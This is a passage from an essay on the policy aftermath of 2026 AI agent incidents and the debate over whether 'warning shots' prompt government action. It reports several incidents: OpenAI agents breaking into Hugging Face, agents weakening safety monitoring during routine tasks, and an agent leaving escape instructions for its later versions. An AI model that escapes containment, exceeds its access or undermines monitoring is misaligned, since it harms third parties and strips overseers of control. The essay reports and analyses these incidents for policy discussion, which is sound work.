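These changes are substantial, and some address what went wrong in July. But the 35 seconds begin only when someone orders a halt, and the July agents had been active for days before anyone intervened. The September incident happened two months after OpenAI disclosed the first, so its earlier fixes hadn't been enough. On 20 October, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring while carrying out routine instructions.

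It is hard to know why OpenAI made these changes. It may have feared new laws, lawsuits or the loss of customers, which would make the changes an example of the incident-driven incentive. Its staff may have been frightened by what they saw. Even without publicity, the company has a selfish reason to contain its agents, since an agent that can break into Hugging Face might also damage OpenAI's own systems.

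The order of events suggests that public exposure mattered. In their letter, the attorneys general cited reports that OpenAI had seen warning signs before July, including an agent that left instructions for later versions of itself on how to escape. If staff concern had been enough, OpenAI might have tightened its containment then. But the break-in was also much worse than the warning signs, so OpenAI may have changed its mind because of the accident itself rather than the exposure.

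The companies had a clear political reason to sign the White House agreement, because they accepted voluntary measures in place of new federal rules. Amodei's motive is less clear, because he asked for stricter safeguards that would also bind his own company. Sceptics suspect that such warnings are meant to advertise how powerful the models are, although only 26% of Americans in the Politico poll agreed.

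OpenAI's future behaviour would be better evidence of its motives than its public statements. If it keeps its new rules after public attention fades, and while a competitor is releasing models faster, fear of bad publicity is unlikely to be the main reason for them. If it relaxes them within a few months of the last headline, publicity probably was the reason.

### The debate over warning shots

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, said at the Senate hearing that the recent incidents "are our warning shots." People who worry about AI have argued for years over whether such incidents would lead governments to do enough to prevent a catastrophe.

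Soares (2022) argued in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* that smaller AI disasters would probably do little to make governments restrict AI. COVID-19 killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, and he thought it should have led governments to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. A ban should have been easy, because only a few researchers wanted to do this work, often with public money. Yet governments kept funding it. Soares therefore saw little reason to expect them to restrict AI, which would be far harder because the industry is rich and powerful and the argument for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract.

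Several people who replied thought he was drawing too much from one case. Governments had acted forcefully after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. They had also prepared for the Y2K computer bug and helped secure the former Soviet Union's nuclear weapons before either caused a disaster. One person proposed that a government's response depends on whether the danger threatens decision-makers personally, whether the harm is sudden and whether workable policies already exist. Another pointed out that activists normally expect important legislation to take six to ten years, so two or three years of failure after a pandemic prove little.

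A defender of Soares answered that these successes weren't good enough. Soares thinks controlling advanced AI is harder than anything governments have managed before, so a response that only matched the one to Y2K would still fall far short. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much governments would need to do. People can be fairly hopeful about 2026 if they think audits and incident reports would make AI safe, but not if they think the world must stop building more capable models, since the House hadn't voted on even the milder bills by mid-September.

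Another reply suggested that AI companies might slow down after a warning shot even if governments did nothing. So far this has been the best prediction of the group. OpenAI paused some of its training within a month of disclosing the break-in, while Congress still had not passed a law more than four months later. But the pauses lasted about two weeks each, and a company can end a voluntary pause at any time.

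A commenter also mentioned a prediction market that gave a 7% chance that some prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. That estimate looks too low after the resignation at Anthropic and the executives' calls for a slowdown, though the incidents were only one of several things that may have changed people's minds.

Elmore objects that a warning shot works only if people already know what such an event would mean, recognise it quickly and see what to do next. She imagines an AI system killing thousands of intensive-care patients. Hospitals would at first blame power cuts or faulty software, and by the time investigators found the true cause, much of the public would have lost interest. The next similar story would worry people less because they had heard it before.

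The July break-in avoided much of this confusion because OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. The confusion remained after the October attack on Epoch AI's website because Epoch couldn't verify which models had taken part. Elmore's first two conditions therefore depend heavily on whether developers admit what happened. A developer that expects to be punished for admitting it has a reason to stay silent, unless the law requires it to report.

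Her third condition fits the history of the FRONTIER Act. Its sponsors had a draft ready, so they could introduce a bill in the week of the disclosure. One reader of Elmore's essay had suggested that campaigners keep policies in reserve in this way for moments when politicians are unusually attentive. However, the bill didn't get a vote.

Fixing a failure can also make people take it less seriously as a warning. *We have been warned*, an essay on the break-in, suggests that either OpenAI could probably patch the problem for a while, which would make a relatively harmless incident seem less important, or the outlook is already hopeless. The author finds it hard to tell which is true. If better containment prevented small escapes but not a large one, the public would see fewer warnings before the worst case.

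Soares told the Associated Press that the July break-in should be a warning "to not make them smarter", and that heeding it would probably require global cooperation. This is consistent with his earlier argument, because he was saying what governments should do, not predicting that they would do it.

It is too early to say that 2026 has proved him right. The two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, yet Congress took 21 months after the second to tighten the rules for approving aircraft. On the same timetable, a law prompted by the July disclosure would pass in the spring of 2028. Hobbhahn told the senators that AI companies could build fully automated AI researchers within two years, so even a law passed that quickly might come only a few months before such systems.
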